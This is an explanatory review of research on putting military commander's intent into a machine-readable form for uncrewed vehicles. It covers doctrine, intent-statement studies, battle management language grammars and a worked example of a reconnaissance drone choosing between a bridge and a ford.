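# Formalizing Commander's Intent for Autonomous and Robotic Systems

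## What a commander's intent is and what a machine must do with it

A commander's intent is a short statement of a military operation's purpose and the conditions that should hold when it ends, often with a few words on key tasks or method. Commanders include it in their orders so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the situation, because a road has flooded, the enemy has moved or the radio has failed. For some thirty years, researchers have tried to put such statements into a form that software can use, mostly for uncrewed air, ground or sea vehicles. Instructions alone are of little use to a vehicle once they stop making sense, but if it also has a usable record of the purpose, it could, in principle, find another way to serve that purpose.

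### Where the intent sits in an order

The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines an order as a communication, spoken, written or signalled, that conveys instructions from superiors to subordinates. The standard format has five paragraphs. "Situation" describes the enemy, the friendly forces and the ground. "Mission" states the unit's job in about a sentence, which NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) requires to cover who, what, when, where and why. "Execution" explains how the commander expects the forces to work together and gives each subordinate its tasks. "Sustainment" covers fuel, supplies and medical care, and "command and signal" covers who is in charge and how to reach them.

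The intent statement belongs in the execution paragraph. The Marine Corps Association's *commanders intent defined* places it in paragraph 3a(1), directly before the concept of operations, and places the higher commander's intent in paragraph 1b, under "situation". US Army orders include the intent from two levels above, according to *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017). A subordinate therefore has both the local purpose and the larger one it serves.

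The mission sentence already contains a "why", and the intent statement adds the conditions that count as success. The intent is supposed to outlast the tasks because, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, the purpose continues to guide action during execution, while the tasks and the method may change as the situation develops.

Armed forces differ on what else the statement should contain. NATO prescribes no format, but its 2026 doctrine sets a minimum for the commander's initial intent: the purpose of the main activities in terms of conditions and objectives, whether those activities run simultaneously or in sequence, which risks the commander does and does not accept, and how all this relates to higher-level objectives. The Australian definition, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), requires purpose, method and end state.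 An earlier US Army definition, cited by Holder, has "key tasks" instead of method. The more method a commander writes into the intent, the less room a subordinate, human or machine, has to depart from the plan.

The end state is the set of conditions that must hold when an operation ends for it to count as a success. In NATO's glossary, the term applies only to the political and strategic level. The US Army and the Australian forces also use it for individual operations, which is the sense that matters for a single vehicle.

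Mission command is a style of command in which the commander states the result wanted and the reason for it, and leaves the method to the subordinate. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) bases it on clear intent and subordinates' freedom to act on that intent. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* summarises it as centralised intent and decentralised execution. The practice goes back to the Prussian army, which rethought its methods after Napoleon defeated it at Jena, and the Germans wrote it into their drill regulation of 1888. The US Army requires subordinates to use their initiative when current orders no longer apply, and the commander's intent sets the limits of that initiative.

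### A bridge, a ford and a relief convoy

This invented example involves no weapons. A small uncrewed aircraft must find a river crossing for a relief convoy. On a grid marked in kilometres, the aircraft's home is at (0,0), a bridge is at (0,12) and a ford is at (5,12). It is 12 km from home to the bridge, 5 km from the bridge to the ford and 13 km from the ford straight home. The direct route home from the ford passes over a village where the airspace is closed, and flying round it adds 4 km. The aircraft covers 1 km a minute, has a range of 40 km and can communicate with its operators within 10 km of home. It takes off at 05:00, its report is due at 06:00 and the convoy leaves at 06:30.

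The task in the order is "inspect the bridge". The intent statement above it might be that the convoy needs a crossing its vehicles can use, and that the convoy commander must know of one by 06:00. The aircraft arrives at 05:12 and finds the bridge destroyed. It is 12 km from home and out of radio range.

| What the aircraft does next | Total distance | Back home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies home, having inspected the bridge | 24 km | 05:24 | The convoy has no crossing |
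| Inspects the ford, flies straight home | 30 km | 05:30 | Ford inspected, closed airspace violated |
| Inspects the ford, flies home round the village | 34 km | 05:34 | Ford inspected, all limits kept |
| Flies 2 km back into radio range to ask, then inspects the ford and goes round the village | about 36.4 km | 05:36 | The same, with the commander's approval |

In the first line, the aircraft follows its order exactly by inspecting the bridge, but the convoy commander learns only where not to go. A second flight to the ford and back would take another 34 minutes, leaving the crew very little time to prepare the aircraft for it if the report is to be on time. Continuing from the bridge to the ford makes the whole flight 12 + 5 + 17 = 34 km, which is within the 40 km range, and brings the aircraft home 26 minutes before the deadline. If the ford is too deep, the convoy commander still finds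 out in time to consider another option.

The order so far doesn't specify whether a 6 km range reserve is enough. A commander who badly needs the aircraft that afternoon might consider it too small. NATO's list covers this decision under the risks that the commander does or does not accept. A human pilot would have some sense of the answer even if the order left it out, but the aircraft has only the information someone has given it.

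### A route, a task, or a purpose with limits

An operator can give the aircraft a route, telling it to fly to (0,12), take pictures, and fly back. The autopilot holds the course and compensates for wind, but its actions don't depend on the state of the bridge.

A task such as "inspect the bridge" gives the machine some freedom of method. It may choose its own path, fly around a rain shower, or circle until the pictures are sharp. But the task also defines when the job is finished, so the machine would count the flight as a success even if it found the bridge destroyed.

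A purpose with limits changes that measure. The machine now has to find a crossing that the convoy can use, report by 06:00, stay out of the closed airspace and keep within its range. At 05:12 the purpose is still unmet, so the machine has grounds to give itself the task of inspecting the ford, which is not in the order. It would not have those grounds if the order gave only a route or a task.

Holder makes much the same distinction for robots, between understanding an intent and just following the commands provided, and treats flexible behaviour in a changing situation as the sign of understanding. Holder drew on published research and input from soldiers, so the distinction describes what military users would expect of a robot and is not evidence that any robot could meet that expectation.

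The limits matter as much as the purpose. Without them, the shortest plan that covers both crossings is the 30 km flight over the village. NATO traces limits on a commander's freedom of action to international law, the mandate, contributing nations' reservations, and constraints of time, space and forces. In the example, the closed airspace is a legal limit and the 40 km range is a physical one. Software has to respect both, even though only a breach of the range limit is sure to become obvious in flight.

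For one bridge and one ford, the commander would do better to leave out intent and write "inspect the bridge; if it is unusable, inspect the ford". That order is short and easy to test, and it leaves the machine nothing to work out. Military planners routinely prepare such alternatives, which NATO's planning doctrine calls branches, in case an assumption proves false. A stated purpose is useful for events that nobody listed, such as a ford that is passable but blocked by a broken-down lorry. A developer therefore has to show that the machine handles unlisted events better than a longer list of branches would, which is much harder than showing that it can reach a ford marked on its map.

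### Four steps from the commander to the machine

Intent can go wrong at several points on its way to a subordinate. In a 2000 article about US Army commanders, the researcher Lawrence Shattuck identified four steps: formulation, communication, interpretation and implementation. He considered them equally important but observed that training and doctrine focused mostly on formulation. Holder applies the same four steps to robots.

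**Formulation** means writing the intent statement. In a 1993 analysis that Holder reports, the psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements and found that they ranged from 21 to 484 words, often with little regard for the content and structure set out in doctrine. An experienced officer can cope with that, but a program that needs the purpose, the end state and the limits in fixed places cannot. Either the commander must fill in those places, or software must extract the information from ordinary prose and report what is missing. The machine also needs an end state that it can check, so "a crossing the vehicles can use" has to be restated as a depth of water, a width of track and a firmness of bank, or at least as something that a camera can estimate.

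**Communication** gets the statement to whoever must act on it. The US Army wants commanders to deliver their intent in person where they can, so that subordinates can ask about specific points. The aircraft in the example passes out of radio range at 05:10, two minutes before it reaches the bridge, so it must already have whatever it needs for the decision aboard. The intent statement will not be enough. Holder concludes that it is not enough even for people, and lists other information a robot may need: the objects it has to recognise and their likely locations, the terrain, the timing of events and the signs that a new phase has begun.

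Good orders for humans make this problem worse because they leave out what soldiers already know. The US Army tells commanders never to repeat in a mission order what standing procedures or common understanding already cover. This saves time between soldiers, but a machine has no such background unless an engineer supplies it. Researchers call the unstated part implicit intent and the spoken or written part explicit intent. The Marine Corps University's *2-29 The Cmdr's Intent* bases the length and detail of the statement on how long the commander and subordinates have worked together and how much operational experience they have. By that rule, a newly delivered autonomous aircraft needs a very long statement because it has neither shared history nor experience.

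**Interpretation** means working out what the statement requires in the current situation. The aircraft's software must classify the picture as a destroyed bridge, infer that the end state is still out of reach, and connect the ford on its map with the word "crossing". The task "inspect the bridge" includes none of these steps. Experienced officers misread intent too, and armies guard against this with the back brief, in which a subordinate explains, before acting, how he or she understands the order and plans to carry it out. The equivalent for the aircraft would be a readable plan, shown on a screen before 05:00, that includes what it will do if the bridge is unusable. An operator who reads there that the trip via the ford is 30 km can see at once that the software has overlooked the village. This check covers only the cases that someone thinks to ask about.

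**Implementation** is choosing an action and carrying it out. Before subordinates depart from an order, the US Army has them consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. The flight to the ford meets both conditions because the convoy does not move until 06:30 and needs a crossing.

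The Army also wants subordinates to consult the commander first if time permits, and to act alone when they cannot make contact or when waiting would lose the opportunity. In this case the aircraft has time to ask. Turning back 2 km to do so would use about 2.4 km of range. The aircraft would still get home, but its reserve would shrink from 6 km to 3.6 km for an answer that the intent statement arguably contains already. Both choices are defensible, and the commander should choose between them before take-off, because software with no rule for this case will follow whatever its programmers happened to assume.

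How far a machine can fill the subordinate's role is unsettled. Hepworth and colleagues considered whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, which include trust, shared understanding, disciplined initiative and the acceptance of risk. For several of these principles, they answered "Yes and No". In their view, the answer depends on what the machine can do, its role and the people around it. The four researchers based these answers on judgement rather than measurement.

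### The order of the work

The builder of the aircraft in the example faces several problems, in roughly this order. The builder must first decide what to tell the machine, then write it in a language that software can read and set limits that software can check. The machine must then act on what it has received. The builder can specify the mission in formal logic and generate a controller from it, or build a software agent that chooses a new plan when the old one fails. Either must cope with the loss of the radio link. Operators also need a practical way of tasking the vehicle, which means giving it a specific job with its place, time and conditions. Designers first offered them menus and restricted dialogue, and later turned to language models. Finally, someone has to test whether the machine has understood, and then get the system into service, which has rarely happened.

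## Deciding what the machine must be told

The Canadian defence scientists Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann (2006), in *The Operational Art*, built a theory of command around explicit and implicit intent. They define command and control as establishing common intent to achieve coordinated action, and intent as an aim together with all its connotations. Intent is common to the extent that people share both its explicit and implicit parts.

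Written procedures coordinate people reliably in situations that someone foresaw, but transfer poorly to others. People who coordinate themselves can cope with surprises, but not dependably. This theory therefore combines explicit intent, which provides control, with implicit intent, which limits what subordinates do when something unexpected happens, without directing them to any one action.

Pigeau and McCann draw intent as a pyramid with the explicit part at the tip. David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski describe the other layers in a chapter of *Command Intent* (2008), edited by Stouffer and Farley. The layer below the tip is what a person has learned from experience, the next is military doctrine and tradition, and the base is the norms and ethics of a society. People absorb these layers over years, mostly by watching others and taking on their attitudes. Bryant, Blais and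 Baranski see no evidence that the layers influence people in the proportions drawn. They also warn that it is circular to explain good command by common intent when the only sign of common intent is good command. In 2008 nobody had an established way to measure common intent, so the pyramid is better used as a checklist than as a tested theory.

### A subordinate with no upbringing

In an earlier review, which Holder summarises, Bryant and colleagues (2001) infer from the theory that people who share less implicit intent need more explicit intent to perform equally well together. They were writing about joint teams, whose members have less background in common. A machine shares even less background with the people it works with. Taken literally, the claim would require a machine's orders to state everything that a human subordinate assumes, and nobody could write all of that down.

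The claim rests on argument rather than measurement. Shattuck's experiment with US Army officers seems to count against it, because the time that commanders and subordinates had worked together made no significant difference to how well their decisions matched. But those officers shared an army and much of a culture, so the experiment varied only the personal layer. It gives little idea of what happens when all the layers are missing.

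Adding sentences to the order does not close the gap either. As Bryant, Blais and Baranski point out, people always interpret explicit words through unstated meanings. Suppose the order to the aircraft defines a usable ford as one with water no deeper than 60 cm. A driver would understand this to mean the depth at the deepest point on the vehicles' path when the convoy arrives. Software might measure near the bank at 05:17, with the river rising.

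*Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (Pigeau and McCann, 2002) describes how trade unions can slow a factory down by having their members do exactly what the rules require and no more. This works because most businesses depend on their staff to solve the many small problems that no rule covers. The paper uses the example to make a point about human motivation, but it also fits machines well, because a machine that has only explicit intent always does only what its rules require.

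The same article assumes that only humans command. It reserves "command" for the creative part of the job, such as changing a plan to suit events, and uses "control" for carrying out and adjusting existing procedures. It warns that an automated system with authority to act cannot accept responsibility for its actions, while the human commander remains responsible and has less authority than before. On this view, the commander has to decide about the ford before take-off and give the aircraft a rule for applying that decision. Someone who rejects the assumption can still reach the same conclusion, because the aircraft will be out of radio range when it needs the decision.

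Not all of this has to go into every order. Holder did not expect robots to make much use of implicit knowledge in the near term, and suggested coding the necessary part as standing rules, such as minimising harm to people or always giving priority to casualties, and adding a way to match rules to missions. Developers can also restrict the machine's vocabulary and reasoning to the situations it is likely to meet. Holder wrote in 2017, before large language models offered another possible source of background knowledge. The practical limit is the operator's time, since there is no reason to use a robot that takes more work to prepare than it saves.

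For the aircraft, this suggests dividing the information by how often it changes. The aircraft's range and the wading depth of each type of lorry belong in stored data, which an engineer enters once and checks. The closed airspace belongs there too, provided someone keeps it current. The commander then needs to supply only what is specific to this flight.

Carl Builder and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed a useful test for that part in 1999. They asked what a commander would have had to tell subordinates before a battle for their later actions to fit the plan, and applied the question to six modern battles. Their ideal list, which Holder reproduces, has ten items, including the signs that the plan is failing and a fallback for when it does. They concluded that complete lists are rare or non-existent in practice. For the aircraft, the equivalent question is what it would have needed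 at 05:00 to act well at 05:12. One easily overlooked answer is a way to recognise a destroyed bridge from the air.

### What officers actually write

Most of the 97 intent statements Gary Klein studied were between 76 and 200 words long. Klein and his colleagues also worked with seven US Army officers, each with more than 20 years' service, to identify the kinds of information such statements contain. From 35 statements from brigade and battalion exercises, they derived seven kinds, which Klein called slots: the purpose or higher-level goals, the objective, the sequence of the plan, its rationale, key decisions, anti-goals (outcomes to avoid) and constraints. Klein then divided each statement into blocks of one idea each and assigned every block to a slot.

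The results come from Keith Stewart's *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009), which compares Klein's study with an Australian and a British one. The Canadian site Line of Sight reposted the article in 2022, so it can look newer than it is. Stewart says Klein's sample had 35 statements, Holder says it had 97, and neither explains how the two sets relate.

Of the 35 statements, 34 described the desired outcome, but only 8 gave any higher-level goal. More than a third of the content dealt with the plan, which the order sets out elsewhere. Marine Corps trainers, writing for the Marine Corps Association in 2001, also complained that commanders often wrote what to do and how to do it instead of why. Some of the statements they saw ran to several pages.

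Klein suspected that the result was partly due to the exercises, which did not represent any division or corps whose goals a commander could have cited. The missing purposes may also have been elsewhere in the orders, which include the higher commanders' intent separately. Still, software that read only the intent paragraph would have found a higher purpose in fewer than one statement in four. Either the software has to read the whole order, or the commander has to enter the purpose separately.

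The Australian researcher P. J. Murphy asked 76 officers, from captain to colonel, to rate Klein's seven slots and an eighth, "mission objectives", on a six-point scale. J. J. Molloy and colleagues asked 103 British personnel, almost all from the army, to name their own categories and then rank them. Stewart matched the two studies' categories as well as he could. In the table, 1 is the highest rank and a dash means the British study produced no equivalent.

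| Component of the intent statement | US statements (Klein) | Australian officers (Murphy) | British personnel (Molloy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission objectives | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Image of the desired outcome | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Purpose of the mission | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan sequence | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Key decisions | 6 | 5 | – |
| Constraints and considerations | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rationale for the plan | 4 | 7 | – |
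| Anti-goals | 8 | 8 | – |

The columns measure different things. Klein ranked the slots by how many statements contained them, in documents that officers wrote under exercise conditions, while Murphy and Molloy recorded what officers said was important. An officer can rate purpose highly and still leave it out of the next order, so the gap between purpose ranking seventh and ranking third or fourth may reflect the difference between practice and opinion as much as any difference between armies. Many of Molloy's participants were also unsure whether the question covered the intent statement or the whole order. A fair comparison would need British and Australian orders and a survey of American officers.

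Stewart nevertheless sees a possible national difference, using a distinction from the command researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes. They associate the British with "problem bounding", in which orders set limits within which subordinates find their own solution, and the US Army with "problem solving", in which orders lead subordinates towards a particular solution. A small survey by A. D. Firth in 2003 suggests a similar difference. Asked whether the task, the purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them, over 80 per cent of 30 British officers chose the intent and none chose the task. Of 30 Americans, 40 per cent chose the intent and roughly 30 per cent the task. But Stewart's claim that the British and Australians attach relatively little importance to plan detail goes further than his table, in which the British rank the plan third, above purpose and in the same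 place as the American statements do. He calls the evidence inconclusive.

Whichever reading is right for armies, a developer has to choose one. Pigeau and McCann picture all possible solutions to a military problem as a large box. A smaller box inside it holds the solutions that are legal, ethical and professional, and the commander's intent occupies part of that smaller box. Of the aircraft's four possible flights, the 30 km flight over the village falls outside the smaller box because it breaks the airspace closure. Flying home from the bridge is lawful but does not serve the intent. The other two flights, with and without a detour to ask permission, both serve it. If intent is a boundary, the software may choose either, and needs only a test of whether a flight is acceptable. If intent points to one solution, the software also has to predict which of the two the commander had in mind.

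It is less clear whether an acceptable solution must include the stated task. Suppose the aircraft receives a message at 05:05 that the bridge is down. Flying straight to the ford would save time and range but leave "inspect the bridge" undone. In a story Stewart recounts, a Prussian officer excused a blunder by saying he had followed orders, and Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he would know when not to obey. Few commanders would give an aircraft that discretion by default, so they need a way to mark the tasks it may drop.

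The format of the statement matters less than its content. Field Marshal Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma, always wrote the intention paragraph of his orders himself. But *Commander's Intent Redux*, by the Canadian officer Matthew Rolls, argues that a separate statement of intent is unnecessary and should be removed from the order, since saying what a unit must do and why ought to be simple. Software does not need a paragraph with a particular heading. If the mission sentence gives the purpose clearly, a second version elsewhere may only introduce a contradiction.

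### Priorities or a prescribed course

Commanders who want to be sure of the outcome tend to prescribe the action. In 2007, Winner and colleagues compared intent statements that listed specific courses of action with statements that listed priorities, such as risk and cost, for choosing a course. They were trying to develop a measure of how similarly people interpret an intent statement. According to Holder, the priorities produced better shared interpretation and better adaptation. Holder's account includes neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, so it supports only the direction of the result.

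In the example, a prescriptive order might read "if the bridge is unusable, inspect the ford and return round the village". An order based on priorities would rank staying out of the closed airspace and keeping a minimum range reserve first, then reporting a usable crossing by 06:00, and then getting the commander's approval for any change of plan, if there is range to spare for asking.

If the minimum reserve is 4 km, the aircraft flies to the ford without asking, because the detour to ask would leave only 3.6 km. If the minimum is 3 km, it turns back and asks. If the minimum is 7 km, it flies home, because even the shorter lawful flight to the ford would leave only 6 km. The minimum reserve therefore determines which of three flights the aircraft makes, and a commander who enters 7 km as a precaution cancels the inspection of the ford, perhaps without noticing.

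The priorities also cover events that the prescriptive order does not, such as a broken-down lorry blocking the ford. With a 4 km minimum, they allow the aircraft to circle for two minutes to see whether the lorry moves, and then require it to leave.

Winner's experiment compared statements written for people, who bring their own background to a word like "risk". Holder suggests applying the result to robots, and in support cites a conversation with an intelligence sergeant who thought soldiers would readily understand priorities such as keeping contact with the enemy before rescuing a comrade. The sergeant's opinion is a reason to expect operators to accept priorities, but it does not show that a machine would apply them sensibly. Software needs the order of the priorities and the thresholds between them, which a human reader can often do without.

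### How much the machine has to work out

How much a commander must say also depends on how much the machine can infer. Holder sorted intent-based behaviour into seven types, roughly by how much interpretation and background knowledge each requires. The right-hand column applies each type to the aircraft.

| Type | What the machine has to work out | Version for the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | Its exact path | "Fly to (0,12) and take pictures" |
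| 2. Ambiguous reference | Which object or place the speaker means | "Look at the far bank" |
| 3. Performance condition | What an abstract condition requires in practice | "Don't disturb the village" |
| 4. Determining the task | What to examine, and how | "Find out whether lorries can use the bridge" |
| 5. Adaptation from a goal | Whether events call for a different task | The bridge is down, so it inspects the ford |
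| 6. Several humans | Whose input counts, and who needs which information | The convoy wants more pictures while the crew wants the aircraft back |
| 7. No regular human input | Which tasks best serve an end state | "Keep the convoy informed of usable crossings all day" |

Each type adds to the information the machine must already have. For a basic command, it needs a list of possible actions, a planned route and a map reference shared with the human. To determine its own task, it must also be told which objects matter, which actions reveal them and what level of certainty it must reach before moving on. Holder mentions 70 and 90 per cent as possible levels. To adapt, it needs an order of priority among tasks, the end state, and the signs that a phase has begun or a plan has failed. To operate for long periods without human input, it also needs a model of risk and reward.

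Holder regards only types 4 and above as real tests of intent, because in types 1 to 3 the human still specifies the task. The sequence is a framework for discussion, and some later types may prove easier to build than earlier ones. Type 6 is a separate problem that can arise with any of the others.

The decision at 05:12 belongs to type 5. Weighing the range lost by turning back to ask also requires some of the risk model that Holder lists under type 7. If the order included the ford as a branch, the same flight would need little more than a basic command. The track would be 34 km in either case, so an observer could not tell from it which kind of machine had flown.

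### Filling in the slots for the aircraft

Klein's slots are a reasonable form for the commander to fill in. The last column below assumes a human crew from the same army, with ordinary training.

| Slot | Entry for this flight | Would a human crew need it in writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A relief convoy leaves at 06:30 and has to cross the river | Yes |
| Objective | By 06:00 the convoy commander knows of a crossing that every vehicle can use | Yes, but without a definition of "can use" |
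| Plan sequence | Inspect the bridge, report, return home | Yes |
| Rationale | The bridge comes first because vehicles need not wade there; the ford is a substitute | No |
| Key decisions | If the bridge is unusable, go on to the ford without asking | Perhaps not, if experienced |
| Anti-goals | Never report a crossing as usable without clear pictures of it; bring the aircraft home | No |
| Constraints | Stay out of the closed airspace; keep 4 km of range in reserve | The airspace, yes; the reserve, no |

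The entries total fewer than 100 words, short even by the standards of Klein's sample. Missing background need not make the statement much longer if the stored data are good, but it does change which slots the commander can safely leave empty. Anti-goals came last in both the American and the Australian rankings, and the British participants produced no such category. One likely reason is that shared training already covers them. Nobody has to tell a pilot not to guess about a ford, for example. But an anti-goal entry may be the only thing that stops the aircraft from making a confident report based on a blurred picture. Rankings of what officers want from one another are therefore a poor guide to which fields a designer should make compulsory.

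The Marine Corps Association's model statement of intent shows how easy it is to miss a limit on what troops may do. Its purpose is to restore a fictional country's border, and its end state places troops on that border, ready to continue into enemy territory "if directed". A Marine reads those two words as an instruction not to cross without further orders, but a program that looked for prohibitions only under a separate heading would miss this instruction because the statement has no such heading.

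One entry for the aircraft still needs work before take-off. Someone who knows the convoy has to replace "every vehicle can use" with figures that allow for even the least capable lorry, and specify what the aircraft should report when its camera cannot measure one of those figures.

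## Writing orders in a language software can read

Once the commander has decided what the aircraft must know, someone has to write it in a form that software can process. Most work on this problem began with training exercises in which a computer simulated the troops and real staff officers commanded them. The officers wrote their orders on a command and control (C2) system, the software an army uses to plan, send orders and track units. The system could store unit names and grid references as data, but the execution paragraph, which contains the tasks and the intent, was free text. The simulation could not process this text, so exercise organisers filled rooms with operators who read each order and entered it by hand.

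A battle management language is a formal language for military orders, requests and reports that software can read without ambiguity. *Implementing a Standards Development Framework for the Coalition Battle Management Language* (Heffner and Gupton, 2013) reports that US Army researchers proposed one in 1999. Such a language is unambiguous only in the mathematical sense that a program can break each valid expression into its parts in just one way. The program can then tell which unit has to do what, but two armies may still disagree about what "secure the airport" involves.

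### Five Ws and seven kinds of "who"

The first developers worked through more than 70 US Army manuals and described each task by who, what, where, when and why, as de Reus, de Krom and colleagues reported in *Battle Management Language* (2008). By 2003 the developers had a prototype for battalion orders.

Soldiers are familiar with these "five Ws", but they are too ambiguous for a program. According to Heffner and Gupton, "who" alone can mean the unit giving the task, the unit receiving it, a supported or supporting unit, the target, the unit making a report or the subject of the report. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009) point out in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* that "where" can mean the unit's position or the place where the action has its effect. For the aircraft, "inspect, (0,12)" could mean flying to the bridge or photographing it from 2 km away.

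The detail needed in the "what" of an order depends on who receives it. Tolk and colleagues note that a bare task name is enough for a unit that can plan for itself, while a robot without that ability may need the task broken down into steps it can execute. They also want the language to include negative tasks, such as not crossing a certain line, because a program won't infer a prohibition from the absence of an instruction.

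### A grammar built around the verb

Ulrich Schade, a linguist at the German defence research institute FKIE, and Michael Hieb of George Mason University in Virginia published a more exact scheme in 2006, known as the Command and Control Lexical Grammar. It takes its vocabulary from the JC3IEDM, a data model that several nations developed so that their C2 systems could exchange information. A basic order (OB) has this general form:

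`OB → Verb Tasker Taskee (Affected | Action) Where Start-When (End-When) Why Label (Mod)*`

The tasker gives the order and the taskee carries it out. In the general form, items in brackets are optional, and the asterisk allows any number of modifiers, such as "cautiously". The label gives the task a unique name so other orders and reports can refer to it.

The verb determines which of these slots an order must fill. De Reus and colleagues counted 65 rules. The rule for "advance" requires a route, while "ambush" requires a location and a target. "Assist" requires another action to assist. "Rest" requires an end time, so a commander can't accidentally leave a unit resting indefinitely. The grammar is "lexical" because it depends on individual words in this way.

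Schade, Kunde and colleagues (2009), in *Harmonizing BML Approaches*, give a short example, which reads as follows without its closing label:

`block BTL COY-A at phase line Tulip start nlt time_point_0`

The battalion orders Company A to block at a line on the map called Tulip, starting no later than ("nlt") a named time. A program reads "block" first and looks up the rule for that verb, which requires two units, a place and a start time. The keyword "at" introduces the place, which the program splits into a qualifier, a type of feature and a name. "Start" introduces the time, which the program splits in the same way. Each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of others regardless of the surrounding words, so linguists call these rules context-free. The result is a tree with the words of the order at the ends of its branches.

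If a required slot is empty, the program can reject the order before anyone acts on it. But even this example omits the "why", which the general format does not mark as optional.

FKIE built an editor that spares commanders from typing any of this. It has drop-down menus, which list only what the grammar allows, and a map on which the user clicks to choose units and places.

### Adding the intent

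A "why" slot can hold only the immediate reason for one task. In *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar*, Hieb and Schade (2007) extended the grammar to cover the intent behind the whole order. They observed that researchers had established methods for modelling situational awareness but not for modelling intent. They also argued that a language can be both unambiguous and expressive if it follows two linguistic principles, completeness and coherence. In the family of grammars they used, an expression is complete if it contains everything its verb requires, and coherent if it contains nothing its verb does not allow.

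The extension follows the US Army's division of intent into expanded purpose, key tasks and end state. In Gustavsson's *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML* (2009), the commander uses the grammar for reports to write the end state as messages that should be true when the operation is over. For a Swedish airport, the messages would report that the airport is operational from a given time and that there is no mortar fire there.

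The original wording in Gustavsson's example was that mortars "can not affect the airport". The formal version requires only that no one is firing, so it would be satisfied even if an enemy mortar crew were within range but not firing. The translation is still grammatical, but it has changed a condition about what the enemy can do into one about what the enemy is doing.

Here is the order for the aircraft in slightly simplified notation. The rule for "reconnoitre" is invented, but it has the same form as the others.

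```
TASKS
reconnoitre Cdr UAS1 Bridge1 at (0,12) start at 05:00
    end nlt 06:00 in-order-to enable label-2 label-1
advance Cdr Convoy along Route1 start at 06:30
    in-order-to supply Town1 label-2

INTENT
purpose     in-order-to enable label-2
key task    reconnoitre Crossing in River-Sector end nlt 06:00
end state   status-report Crossing operational in River-Sector
                start nlt 06:00 label-3
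```

The first task in the order is to inspect the bridge so that the second, the convoy's journey, can take place. A program can verify some of this order from the grammar alone, but it needs stored data about the aircraft and the terrain for other checks. It can treat a few words only as labels.

| Part of the order | What software can check | What stays a label |
|---|---|---|
| `reconnoitre` | The order fills every slot the verb requires | How good a look counts as an inspection |
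| `UAS1`, `(0,12)` | The aircraft exists, and 24 km there and back is within its 40 km range | – |
| `05:00`, `06:00`, `06:30` | The inspection ends before the convoy leaves | – |
| `enable label-2` | A task with that label exists | What the convoy needs in order to move |
| `Crossing operational` | Both words are in the vocabulary | Which vehicles can cross, and in what depth of water |

The order also contains a mistake that none of these checks would find. Its end state holds as soon as a usable crossing exists. If the ford has been shallow all week, the end state is already true at 05:00, and the aircraft can meet it without taking off. The commander wanted the convoy commander to know of a crossing, so the end state needs another line requiring a report to reach the convoy commander by 06:00.

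Writing the end state as a report has one major practical advantage. At 05:12 the aircraft reports that Bridge1 is not operational. This status report has the same form as the end state, so software can compare the two and find that the goal is still unmet. With the free-text order, an operator would have had to notice this. But neither the grammar nor the order connects the word "Crossing" with the ford 5 km away.

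Gustavsson's notation may also let a commander leave out the purpose. It puts the purpose and the key tasks in round brackets, but not the end state. If round brackets mark optional elements here, as they do elsewhere in the grammar, an intent consisting only of an end state is valid. Klein found that officers tend to write only the end state, so the software would accept what they usually write without warning them that the purpose is missing.

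### Effects, likelihoods and the commander's style

Gustavsson, an engineer at the Swedish company Saab, worked with Hieb on the Operations Intent and Effects Model, which connects an intent to possible actions. In the model, a decision maker looks at the initial state and produces a command intent, which includes an end state. Actions cause effects, the effects bring about the end state, and the order describes the actions or the effects. A planner can therefore work backwards from the end state to a list of actions that might achieve it.

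A new rule in the grammar describes an effect by its reason, a verb, what is affected, who carries it out, a likelihood and a label. In Gustavsson's example, the reason is to suppress the mortar fire, and the table gives the likelihood that each action against the enemy company will do so.

| Action against the enemy company | Mechanised infantry company | Two Gripen jets |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
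| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
| Divert | 40% | 10% |

The figures are only illustrative. On likelihood alone, the planner would send the jets to destroy the company. But the model also has "expressives", which record the commander's style on matters such as risk, force, diplomacy, ethics and creativity. If the commander sets the use of force to "low", the software removes "destroy" because doctrine treats the other two actions as less violent. The best remaining option is to disrupt the company with infantry, with a likelihood of 60 per cent.

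The commander has given up 30 percentage points of likelihood by choosing one word. Someone who prefers low force might accept that loss but refuse a larger one, and "low" doesn't specify the limit. Similarly, "risk: low" doesn't specify whether the aircraft should keep 4 km or 7 km of range in reserve. The software needs the number, and the word adds little to it.

Listing ethics and norms as matters of style is also odd. A commander may reasonably choose how much range to risk, but not whether the airspace closure applies. A builder who adopted expressives would have to keep legal limits out of them.

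For the aircraft, the effects rule could produce two rows, one for inspecting the bridge and one for inspecting the ford, each with the likelihood of finding a usable crossing. When the aircraft finds the bridge destroyed, that row's likelihood falls to zero and the ford becomes the best remaining choice. The aircraft can change its plan this way only because somebody wrote the row for the ford in advance, so the rows are a list of branches with probabilities attached.

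*Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism* (Gustavsson, Hieb and colleagues, 2009) offered the model to the committee drafting an international battle management language. Gustavsson's thesis, *Modelling, Formalising, and Implementing Intent in Command and Control Systems*, reports a series of demonstrations in which existing C2 systems and simulators exchanged, displayed and executed intent in this form. The demonstrations support the claim that the software can handle the representation. Testing its value would require comparing how the same units act on orders with and without the formal intent. *The Operations Intent and Effects Model* (Gustavsson and Hieb, 2013) recommends the model for mixed forces of humans and robots, on the grounds that both must be able to interpret the same intent.

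### Teaching software that a ford is a crossing

The missing connection between "Crossing" and the ford is a job for an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and their relations. The JC3IEDM already distinguishes types of object from individual objects, so it can record that Ford1 is a ford. Software that has to draw conclusions also needs rules, which engineers can write in first-order logic, the standard logic for statements about "all" and "some":

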